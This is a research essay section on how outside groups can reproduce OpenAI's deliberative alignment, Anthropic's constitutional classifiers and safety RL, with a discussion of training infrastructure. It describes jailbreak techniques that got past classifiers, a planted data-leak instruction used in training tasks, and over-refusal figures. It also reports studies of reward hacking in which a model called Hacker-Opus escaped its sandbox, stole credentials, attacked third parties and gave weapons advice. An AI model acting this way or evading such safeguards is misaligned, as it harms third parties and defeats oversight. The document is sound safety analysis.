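OpenAI published its grader prompts and code along with the Rule-Based Rewards paper. Closed laboratories more often publish only the method and results (level 2 of the scale above) and keep the data and models private. OpenAI did this with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Anthropic did it with constitutional classifiers, separate models that read a chatbot's conversations and block dangerous ones. Outside groups have since built their own versions of both, so we can see how much another developer can reproduce from a description alone.

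### How deliberative alignment works

In most safety training, human labellers or grader models apply the developer's rules to example responses, and the model has to infer the rules from the results without seeing their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching the model the text directly, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who runs a pornographic website asks for a payment method that the police can't trace. A request like this would go through training as follows.

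1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It assigns each prompt a safety category, in this case illicit behaviour, and adds its policy for that category to the prompt.
3. The helpful-only model reasons about the policy in writing and then answers, here with a refusal.
4. A grader model that can also read the policy scores the result, and OpenAI discards the poor examples.
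5. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and uses SFT to train the model on the question, the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning still refers to the policy, so the model has to learn what the policy contains.
6. In an RL stage, the model answers more prompts, and the grader scores the answers with the policy in view.

Deliberative alignment removes one of the more expensive parts of a safety recipe, because nobody has to write or label the answers by hand. It instead needs a model that can already reason well about a policy. Few outsiders had one in December 2024, but DeepSeek released R1 a month later.

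OpenAI reports that its o1 model did better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not.

The method also left some weaknesses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

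For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the same sequence of stages but changed what it rewarded. One reward model scores the safety of the answer, $s$, and another scores its helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The total is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

In an invented example, full instructions for igniting the charge score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so the reward is 0.2. An answer that leaves out the numbers but points the user to safety standards and licensed professionals scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward is 0.6, so training would favour it. OpenAI tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. On malicious prompts, it raised the helpfulness of safe answers by more than one point on a four-point scale,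 because the model offered safe alternatives instead of just refusing.

Another group could copy this formula more easily than the weighted sum in Rule-Based Rewards. A safety score of zero cancels any helpfulness score, so nobody has to fit weights to balance the two. But the safety score has to distinguish small violations from serious ones, and many public classifiers are trained only to separate safe from unsafe.

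### Training data that contains the policy

OpenAI could not easily publish its training examples without revealing its internal policies, because the reasoning in the examples refers to those policies, often closely. Yuan and colleagues print a sample of o3's reasoning in which the model puts a line about weapons instructions in quotation marks, apparently recalling it from the policy. Anyone with the full dataset could probably reconstruct much of the policies' text.

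This is exposure in the sense defined earlier. Redaction would not help much, because if OpenAI cut the policy out of the reasoning, another developer's model could no longer learn the policy from it. OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the *Model Spec* (2025), but the public version "may not include every detail".

OpenAI's test data can be private too. Yuan and colleagues compared their models on about 9,000 anonymized prompts from ChatGPT users, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

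### Rebuilding it with open models

Several groups published open versions in 2025. One of them, STAR-1, was designed to make reasoning models safer with only 1,000 examples. Its larger collection, STAR-41K, is a public set of prompts sorted by category. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) at the University of Maryland used that collection to test the whole method. They paired each of seven teacher models, which write the reasoning, with each of six student models, which learn from it. The table compares what they used with what OpenAI disclosed.

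| Input | What OpenAI disclosed | What Pathmanathan and Huang used |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | Published | The same order |
| Policies | Partly published | Nine short policies, printed in full |
| Prompts sorted by category | Described | STAR-41K |
| Model that writes the reasoning | Described; weights withheld | Open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters |
| Model that learns from it | Described; weights withheld | Open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters |
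| Grader | Described | Llama Guard 3 8B, a public safety classifier |
| Reasoning and answers | A few samples | New ones, written by the teachers |

The method worked with these substitutes, at least in part. Pathmanathan and Huang attacked two of the student models with PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak until it works on another. The training reduced the attack success rate from 68% to 18% against a 7B Qwen model, but only from 88% to 68% against a 1B Llama model.

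The choice of teacher mattered a great deal, but larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students, even though they gave safer answers themselves. Some large teachers did worse with a particular student than smaller ones did. Small teachers damaged their students' general abilities. When a 14B Qwen student learned from a 1.5B teacher, it lost 48% to 57% of its performance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, probably because it had learned to reason like a much weaker model.

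The students also kept some unsafe habits. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, they found many prompts on which a student had failed in a single attempt but gave a safe answer more than half the time. To predict which answers would be unsafe, they ran each prompt and answer through both the trained student and the original model it came from. They then compared the two models' internal states $h$ at the last token by cosine similarity:

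$$\text{sim} = \frac{h_{\text{new}}\cdot h_{\text{old}}}{\|h_{\text{new}}\|\,\|h_{\text{old}}\|}.$$

The result is close to 1 when the two states point in nearly the same direction. Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, so the researchers tried picking the least similar of the eight. This reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, while picking at random made almost no difference. Picking the least similar answer also lowered mathematics scores by about 8% and general-knowledge scores by about 11%, which is a substantial loss.

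Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe answers come from the original model. That is plausible, but similarity doesn't establish the cause. Training taught the students to write reasoning and refusals based on a policy, so the original and trained versions would differ most on such text, whatever produced the unsafe answers.

The grader, Llama Guard, is another weak point. It normally judges a response by its own list of hazards. It can catch a dangerous answer, but it wasn't designed to check whether a student applied the right one of the nine policies. Pathmanathan and Huang also chose it partly because they could use it to both reward and judge the students. A student could therefore look safer by learning which harmful answers Llama Guard misses.

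### Rules or cases

Other outside work questions how useful the policy text is. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that models given explicit rules match requests against the list, and then help less with harmless prompts and remain vulnerable to hazards the list leaves out. The paper proposes training models with RL on a variety of cases, which improved safety and reduced over-refusal.

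If this holds for OpenAI's models, the company may have withheld the more useful part of its recipe. Outsiders can read many of its rules in the Model Spec, but they do not have the prompts used to train its models to apply them. OpenAI's internal policies might also contain many worked cases, which would make the contrast between rules and cases less sharp.

### How constitutional classifiers work

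Anthropic's method leaves the chatbot unchanged and trains other models to guard it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a defense against universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous subject. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need many detailed answers, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful to them.

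The process starts with a written constitution that lists harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A helpful-only model writes requests on these topics and answers to them. Anthropic then removes accidental refusals, translates and paraphrases the examples, and disguises some with known jailbreaks. Another model generates further attacks. Anthropic adds a large amount of harmless material and trains one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the chatbot's answers.

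The output classifier has to work while the chatbot is still writing, since users see the text as it appears. After each token $k$, it predicts the probability $p_k$ that the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_k),$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer and $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The second term, binary cross-entropy, is small when the predictions are close to $y$. The first, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the classifier to keep predicting ordinary text, which makes the learning more stable. During training, Anthropic gradually replaces the current prediction with the highest one so far. This matches how the product works, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop an answer.

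Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it would not have been usable as a product.

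An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These results come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused nearly half of its users. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved, practical system only with automated attacks and a sample of the human attacks on the prototype. It resisted that sample better than the prototype did, but the attackers had designed those prompts for the prototype.

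### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two kinds of attack that the original pair of classifiers handled badly. An attacker could split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and ask the chatbot to reassemble it. An attacker could also have the chatbot answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that a classifier reading only the answer would not detect the harmful content.

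Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It then cut the cost by having a smaller classifier screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic. The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which works from the internal state $h_t$ that the guarded model has already computed at each token:

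$$p_t = \sigma(w\cdot h_t + b).$$

Training only finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so the probe takes almost no compute to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores. The table gives results for four designs, with compute relative to the original design.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
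|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and convincing. The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities, only one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the two-stage version. If the two were equally robust, testers would still have nearly a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. It is encouraging that no tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

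Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Their rebuild of the earlier design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of that improvement probably came from something other than the new design, such as better training data or different thresholds.

### What Anthropic withheld, and an outside version

Anthropic published a good deal about how the system works. The 2025 paper includes the chemical-weapons constitution, the loss function and practical advice, such as a warning that poor-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse. The 2026 paper adds details such as the weights for combining the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic also described the architecture to the people it paid to attack the system, so the system's security evidently did not depend on keeping the basic design secret.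 But Sharma and colleagues "omit certain details to preserve system security", and Anthropic has not published the training data.

Anthropic collected the harmless material in the 2025 system from outside contractors instead of users' chats, so customers' privacy is not an obstacle to releasing it. If the contractors' terms allowed it, the harmless examples would be much safer to release than the harmful ones, which include detailed answers about weapons. The harmless examples would also be useful, since Sharma and colleagues found that a better list of harmless topics reduced false alarms.

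In July 2026, Astroware AI released a family of filters that it describes as the first open-weight implementation of the method. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adopts the use of a written constitution, the generation of training data from it, and the emphasis on harmless examples. The table shows what its developers had to supply themselves.

| Input | What Anthropic disclosed | What HaloGuard's developers used |
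|---|---|---|
| Order of the steps | Published | Similar, but only for requests |
| Constitution | Published for chemical weapons | 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories |
| Training examples | Described | About 1.26 million of their own |
| Underlying model | Named; weights withheld | Qwen3.5, in two sizes |
| Trained classifiers | Withheld | Released |
| Attacks by human testers | Results and a few examples | Their own red teaming |

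HaloGuard's developers also generated contrastive prompts, like those in Tulu 3's safety data, for every harmful subcategory. For example, a request for a phishing email to rob bank customers might be paired with a question about how bank staff can recognize such an email.

Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. It has 0.8 billion parameters and had the best average F1 score among the open filters compared, some of which are over 30 times larger. Astroware, the model's developer, attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks.

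These error rates are weak evidence of whether HaloGuard is better or worse than Anthropic's system. HaloGuard covers general safety, while Anthropic's classifiers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Benchmarks also deliberately include many borderline prompts, which are rare in ordinary traffic, so a classifier would probably raise far more false alarms on a benchmark.

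The more important difference is that HaloGuard does not read the chatbot's answers, though its developers plan to add this later. Leaving it out probably made the project much easier, because a filter for requests can learn from harmful questions without any dangerous answers. But it means HaloGuard lacks the part of Anthropic's system that can catch a disguised question once the chatbot starts to answer it.

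Anthropic's probe would be harder still to share. Its weights are fitted to the internal states of one Claude model and would not work on another. Someone running an open-weight model could train a new probe for it, but a business using a closed model through an API has no access to those states. Any filter protects an open-weight model only while the person running the model leaves the filter on.

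### How much the substitutes explain

Replacing OpenAI's teacher clearly caused some of the damage in the Maryland study, since the loss of general ability was worst with the smallest teachers. OpenAI avoids this mismatch because its model learns from reasoning it wrote itself. The mixed safety results probably have a similar cause, since a style of reasoning that suits a 70B model may not suit a 1B student.

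The unsafe habits are harder to explain. Pathmanathan and Huang trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones, so the students may have kept more of their old behaviour than they would have under full training. The students had also been through other companies' post-training, while OpenAI started from a model with no safety training. But o3 gave inconsistent answers about the pyrotechnic charge even though OpenAI used its own models, data and policies, so at least some of the weaknesses probably come from the method.

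Outsiders could now run a fairer test by having a large open-weight reasoning model write its own training examples from a published policy, grading them with a model given the same policy, and training all of the first model's weights. A copy of the model with its refusals removed could stand in for the helpful-only version. If the trained model still scored well below OpenAI's models on the same public tests, the withheld prompts and policies would be a more likely explanation.

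For constitutional classifiers, other developers mostly lack data from attackers. Anthropic compared its 2026 designs partly on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past its defences, and no public benchmark contains attacks aimed so closely at this kind of filter. Another developer could collect its own attack data. Anthropic's 2025 programme paid out $95,000 in total, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford, though staff time and computing would cost extra.

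## How safety reinforcement learning depends on infrastructure and scale

Deliberative alignment ends with an RL stage that takes only a few sentences to describe, but running such a stage requires several programs working together across many GPUs (the chips that train and run models). How those programs round numbers, divide work and handle crashes can change what the model learns, even if the prompts and the reward stay the same.

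### How an RL training system works

The start-up Prime Intellect published its RL software along with a model trained with it. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a generation service runs copies of the model to write responses, a trainer updates the model's weights, and an orchestrator passes data between the two. Environments supply the tasks and the scoring. When a task involves running code, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes can do no damage.

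NVIDIA's safety tasks for Nemotron 3 Ultra included support tickets with a planted instruction to leak data. A task like that would go through the system as follows.

1. The orchestrator asks the generation service for 16 attempts at the task.
2. In each attempt, the model reads the ticket, calls tools in a sandbox, reads the results and continues until it has finished.
3. A grader gives the attempt 1 if no data leaked and 0 if some did.
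4. The system subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 12 attempts were safe, the average is 0.75, so each safe attempt gets +0.25 and each leak gets −0.75.
5. The trainer makes the text of the safe attempts more likely and the text of the leaks less likely.
6. The generation service loads the new weights.

If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Prime Intellect therefore discards tasks that the model always or never solves. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection similarly dropped safety tasks that Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, already handled reliably after SFT. Another model may therefore learn very little from a published set of RL prompts, because prompts that are informative for one model can be too easy or too hard for another.

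Some of Reflection's data is tied even more closely to one model. To teach Beam to admit when it didn't know something, Reflection had an earlier version answer each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. Reflection then took examples of admitting ignorance from the questions that the earlier version never got right. If a model that knew more were trained on the same examples, it would learn to decline questions it could have answered.

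Speeding up training also affects the responses the model learns from. Some responses take much longer to generate than others, so a system that waits for the slowest one leaves most of its GPUs idle. INTELLECT-3's generation service avoids this wait by loading new weights while responses are still being generated, so a single response may come from several versions of the model. Senghaas and colleagues discard responses generated by more than eight versions. Without these mid-response updates, each training step took more than twice as long.

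Systems also differ in how they treat failures. Prime Intellect leaves a response out of training if its sandbox crashes. Reflection had a separate judge model review solutions that passed the automated checks, and counted a solution as a failure if the judge didn't reply after several retries. Accepting unreviewed solutions instead would sometimes reward cheating that the judge would have caught. Giving crashed attempts a score of zero could teach the model to avoid any tool that crashes often. A written recipe can easily leave out such rules.

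### An averaging error in Tulu 3

While developing Tulu 3, Ai2 found that models trained with its own code did worse than models trained on other systems with the same data. Lambert and colleagues traced most of the gap to the way a widely used software library averaged the loss during supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose a batch contains a 10-token refusal with a total loss of 20 and a 100-token coding answer with a total loss of 100. If $\ell_i$ is the total loss on example $i$ and $n_i$ its number of tokens, the average per token is

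$$\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{n_1+n_2} = \frac{20+100}{10+100} \approx 1.09.$$

A GPU often cannot hold a whole batch, so the software splits it into smaller pieces. If each example lands in its own piece and the software averages within the pieces first, the result is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1}+\frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{10}+\frac{100}{100}\right) = 1.5.$$

The two calculations weight the examples differently. In the first, the refusal gets 9% of the weight because it has 10 of the 110 tokens, while in the second it gets half. Refusals tend to be much shorter than coding answers, so the error could give the same safety data several times as much weight on one machine as on another with more memory.

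Ai2 fixed the problem by summing the losses instead of averaging them. The total is 120 however the software divides the batch. The size of each update then grows with the number of tokens in the batch, so a team that makes this change also has to retune its learning rate.

RL implementations also differ in how they average the loss over tokens. Prime Intellect divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, while the original version of GRPO, the RL algorithm behind many of these systems, averages within each response first. Under the original version, each token of a 1,000-token unsafe answer gets only a tenth of the correction it would get in a 100-token one. Both methods are valid, but a group that copied the reward and used the other average would be running a different recipe.

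### When generation and training disagree

The generation service and the trainer usually run different software, because one is built to generate text quickly and the other to compute gradients. They round numbers differently, so the same weights can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The trainer then updates the model using probabilities that don't quite match the ones used to generate the response.

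Small differences can add up over a long response, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the trainer's probability is 1% higher at every token, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000.$$

This example is extreme because real errors go in both directions and partly cancel. If each error were 1% up or down at random, the ratio after 1,000 tokens would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4. But some errors are systematic, and others are far larger than 1%. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork and change its probability a lot.

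In principle, multiplying each response's update by the full ratio would correct for the mismatch. In practice one response could then count 21,000 times as much as another and ruin the run. Senghaas and colleagues correct each token separately. With $k_t$ as the trainer's probability for token $t$ divided by the generator's, they multiply that token's update by

$$M(k_t) = \begin{cases} k_t & \text{if } 0.5 \le k_t \le 5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

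If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the trainer gives it 0.33, the weight is 1.1. If the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.50, the ratio is 25 and the correction masks the token. In the 1% example, every token gets a weight of 1.01, so no weight becomes very large. The correction introduces some bias because it ignores how earlier mismatches changed the model's chances of reaching that point in the response. Senghaas and colleagues found the masking critical, since without a correction the mismatch could crash a run several days in.

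For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA also masked tokens with extreme ratios. It trained only on responses from the current version of the model, so that outdated weights did not add to the mismatch. It then froze the router. Reflection kept training its router, but recorded which subnetworks each token used during generation and had the trainer use the same ones.

A model that trains smoothly could still learn to refuse less than it should, which is harder to notice than a crashed run. If a model almost never refuses a certain harmful request, the generator might give the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.001. If the trainer gives it 0.006, the ratio is 6 and the mask removes the token that training should make more likely. This probably happens most with rare tokens, because a small absolute error in their probability is a large relative one. It is unclear how often this affects safety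 training, but anyone rerunning a recipe on different software should measure refusals again, even if the reward curve looks the same.

### What RL costs

Ai2 has published unusually complete figures on the GPU time and energy that RL uses, in a study of the development of Olmo 3 (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*). The table covers the final post-training runs, without the SFT on reasoning examples that both versions share.

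| Model | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 4,169 | 4,646 |
| 7B Think | 10,046 | 8,524 |
| 32B Instruct | 7,128 | 5,659 |
| 32B Think | 96,561 | 98,464 |

The 32B reasoning model needed 17 times as much energy as the version that answers directly, and generating responses during RL accounted for 87% of that energy. The responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step. As a result, the trainer's GPUs were idle roughly 75% of the time, even after considerable engineering. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the final run would cost about $190,000, compared with about $14,000 for the 32B Instruct model.

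The final run also accounts for only a small part of the computing time. Morrison and colleagues found that failed runs, comparisons and searches for good settings made up 82% of the total for the whole project, and between 91% and 93% for RL. For each hour of the final RL runs, Ai2 therefore ran 10 to 13 hours of experiments. A group that receives a tested recipe can skip many of these, so the settings and the record of failures are some of the most valuable things a developer can publish, though they would be just as valuable to a competitor.

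Other projects were larger. Prime Intellect used 512 GPUs for two months, including supervised fine-tuning and preliminary experiments. During reinforcement learning, it assigned 352 GPUs to generation and 128 to training. Reflection's system for Beam had up to 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training. Its main runs produced more than 80 million responses.

Besides money, groups outside the leading laboratories need good tools. Senghaas and colleagues write that in 2025, open-source tools lagged behind those inside the laboratories in training software, environments and stable recipes. Many frameworks were hard to modify and built their environments into the training code, which made the environments hard for other groups to reuse. Prime Intellect packages each environment as a separate module that anyone can install.

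Sandboxes needed a lot of engineering as well. With a standard design, thousands of sandboxes sent every command through one central control system, and a command that should have taken milliseconds took up to 2.5 seconds. An agent that used all 200 turns allowed in the software engineering tasks could have spent over eight minutes waiting. Prime Intellect built a faster route that bypasses the control system. It open-sourced the model, the training framework and the environments, but it describes the sandboxes as a cloud service, so a group that wants the same speed may have to pay for the service or build its own.

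INTELLECT-3's training tasks covered mathematics, code, science, logic, web research and software engineering, with no category for safety. Its release therefore includes much of the infrastructure for safety RL but no safety tasks. Such tasks would be fairly easy to add, because the system accepts any environment in the right format.

### Production environments and reward hacking

Training environments can also make a model less safe by accident. If a coding task has a flawed test, the model may get full marks by tampering with the test instead of fixing the program, a form of reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to do this in the coding environments Anthropic uses to train its commercial models also became misaligned in other ways.

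In a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. They wanted to approximate what normal training might produce if Anthropic had put less effort into preventing and detecting reward hacking.

The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, cheated in training and behaved much worse in other settings. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It attacked a third party's infrastructure even after describing that infrastructure as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader, so training unrelated to weapons had weakened one of its most important refusals. In tests without a clear grader, or without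 a harmful way to score highly, the model appeared aligned.

Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effect of cheating from the effect of a large amount of extra RL. The best control would be a model trained for equally long on the same 80 environments with the flaws fixed. The researchers chose environments for their flaws, so the results probably overstate what a carefully run project would produce.

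Outsiders would need Anthropic's environments, starting model and computing power to repeat this experiment exactly. If Anthropic published the environments, competitors could use them to train commercially valuable skills into their own models, and other people could use the flaws to build models that cheat. An outside group can build its own hackable environments, but if its results differ, it has to work out whether the tasks, the model or the scale caused the difference.

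Models that are about equally able to exploit flaws in a task can differ greatly in how often they do so without being told to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two open-weight models on examples of exploits and testing them on 13 new types of exploit. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%. A laboratory could therefore test a set of hackable tasks on one model, find little cheating and publish the tasks, and another group's model might respond quite differently.

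Another open experiment used Olmo 3 to test whether RL makes models care about pleasing their grader. In the original study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

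An independent researcher tried the same method on Olmo 3 and found no such effect (vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 is much smaller than leading models, and its training relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, which may have offered fewer chances to cheat. The effect may appear only with more RL, or with more varied and more hackable tasks. The replication was possible because Ai2 published versions of its model from before and after RL. But without OpenAI's models and environments, it cannot show why the two results differ.

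### How the mix of tasks decides which traits spread

RL can spread habits that the reward never mentions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under natural selection. In a simplified form, one small training step changes the average of a trait by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[z] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,z).$$

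Here $z$ is 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $r$ is the reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. If a share $p$ of responses show the trait and their average reward is $d$ higher than that of the rest, the covariance of $z$ and $r$ is $p(1-p)d$. With $d = 0.2$, it is 0.05 for a trait found in half of the responses but only about 0.002 for one found in 1% of them. If a trait never appears, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot spread, even if it would receive a high reward.

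The paper tested this on a small artificial model whose reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. The researchers made a separate trait correlate with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes.

Some of the tasks Reflection used to train Beam rewarded the agent for questioning a simulated user who had left out necessary information. Beam then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, so Reflection had to add two penalties to the helpfulness reward, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer. A group that copied only the safety tasks would not know that it might need these corrections, or would not need them because its other tasks were different.

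When a run combines several environments, the overall pressure on a trait is roughly the average of its covariances, weighted by how much of the training each environment supplies. Reflection's safety tasks had five harmful prompts for every harmless one. Suppose that refusing has a covariance of +0.05 with reward on the harmful prompts and −0.05 on the harmless ones. The overall pressure is then

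$$\tfrac{5}{6}(0.05) - \tfrac{1}{6}(0.05) \approx 0.033,$$

so refusal spreads in general unless the model learns to tell the prompts apart. Beam's results fit this pattern. During RL, its refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Safety was only 5% of this run, so the other 95% may have contributed too.

The training mix could matter more for subtler traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model earn reward in every environment, while a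 trick for fooling one test works only in that test's environment. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

If this theory is right, a developer that publishes only its safety tasks leaves out much of what determines the result, as the SafeTulu experiments suggested for SFT data. But the theory has not been tested at the scale of a commercial model's full training run, and the Olmo 3 replication shows that a large amount of RL does not always produce reward-seeking.

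Useful traits can also generalize beyond the data used to train them. OpenAI added a small amount of data to a broader RL run to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on many tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, including in subjects the data did not cover. OpenAI did not publish the environments or the data.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built open versions and reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B. They needed only 100 training steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or 51,200 responses in all. They rented the training system as an online service and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The gains were much weaker on two newer models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these models, or that the models had less room to improve. The experiment suggests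 that not all safety RL needs a huge cluster, but also that better models need better data, and OpenAI kept its data private.

### Which behaviours need the infrastructure

Teaching a model to refuse plainly harmful requests requires little of this infrastructure. SFT alone can make a large difference with a small set of safety examples, and it accounted for nearly all of Olmo 3's improvement on harmful prompts. Even in Beam's very large training run, most of the refusal behaviour seems to have been present before RL began.

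Reflection trained one model for conversation and safety and another for coding and reasoning. It then combined them by having a third model write responses and learn to match the word-by-word probabilities of one or the other. The combined model refused 4.4% fewer harmful requests than the safety model and answered 9.9% more harmless ones. On these tests, the changes from RL and from combining the models nearly cancelled out over weeks of training. The finished model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests than the model did after SFT and answered about 1.6% fewer harmless ones.

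Model size had a larger effect. When Reflection trained safety models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters on the same data, the larger one refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests and did only slightly worse on harmful ones. A university that trained a small model on Reflection's safety data could therefore get many more needless refusals even if it made no mistakes in training. More RL might not help, since RL made Beam refuse more harmless requests.

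Infrastructure matters far more for models that act. A developer cannot list in advance every way an agent might leak a file, exceed its permissions or cheat on a test. The agent has to attempt tasks in a sandbox, often over many steps, and a grader has to see what it did. These tasks produce long responses, which take a lot of compute to generate and let numerical errors build up more. Agents also train on them alongside coding and office tasks that can teach an agent to work around obstacles. Safety training for agents is therefore hard to separate from the training that makes them useful.

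Conversational tests can miss this kind of failure. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary alignment evaluations gave little sign of a problem with Hacker-Opus. Reflection also found that its combined models sometimes needed strong cues in a prompt before they behaved like the safety model. A group with eight GPUs could train a model to refuse harmful questions and check that it does. Testing whether those refusals survive several weeks of RL on coding tasks would be much harder for the group, because it requires a large system and a realistic set of environments.

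## Whether safety training can be separated from product quality

An agent that leaks files or cheats on its tasks is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. A laboratory could therefore argue that publishing its safety training would help its rivals improve their products. This argument is strong for some kinds of safety training and weak for others, and laboratories also have unrelated reasons for secrecy.

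### A safety method that sold chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a reward model learns from their choices, began as alignment research. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, hoping to build more ambitious safety methods on top of it. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022.

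Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends that research, arguing that RLHF was not very important commercially at the time because training on example responses worked nearly as well. A commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano gave more weight to ChatGPT's conversational format and easy access. He was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once the commenter explained that total investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, so the increase was 2% to 5%.

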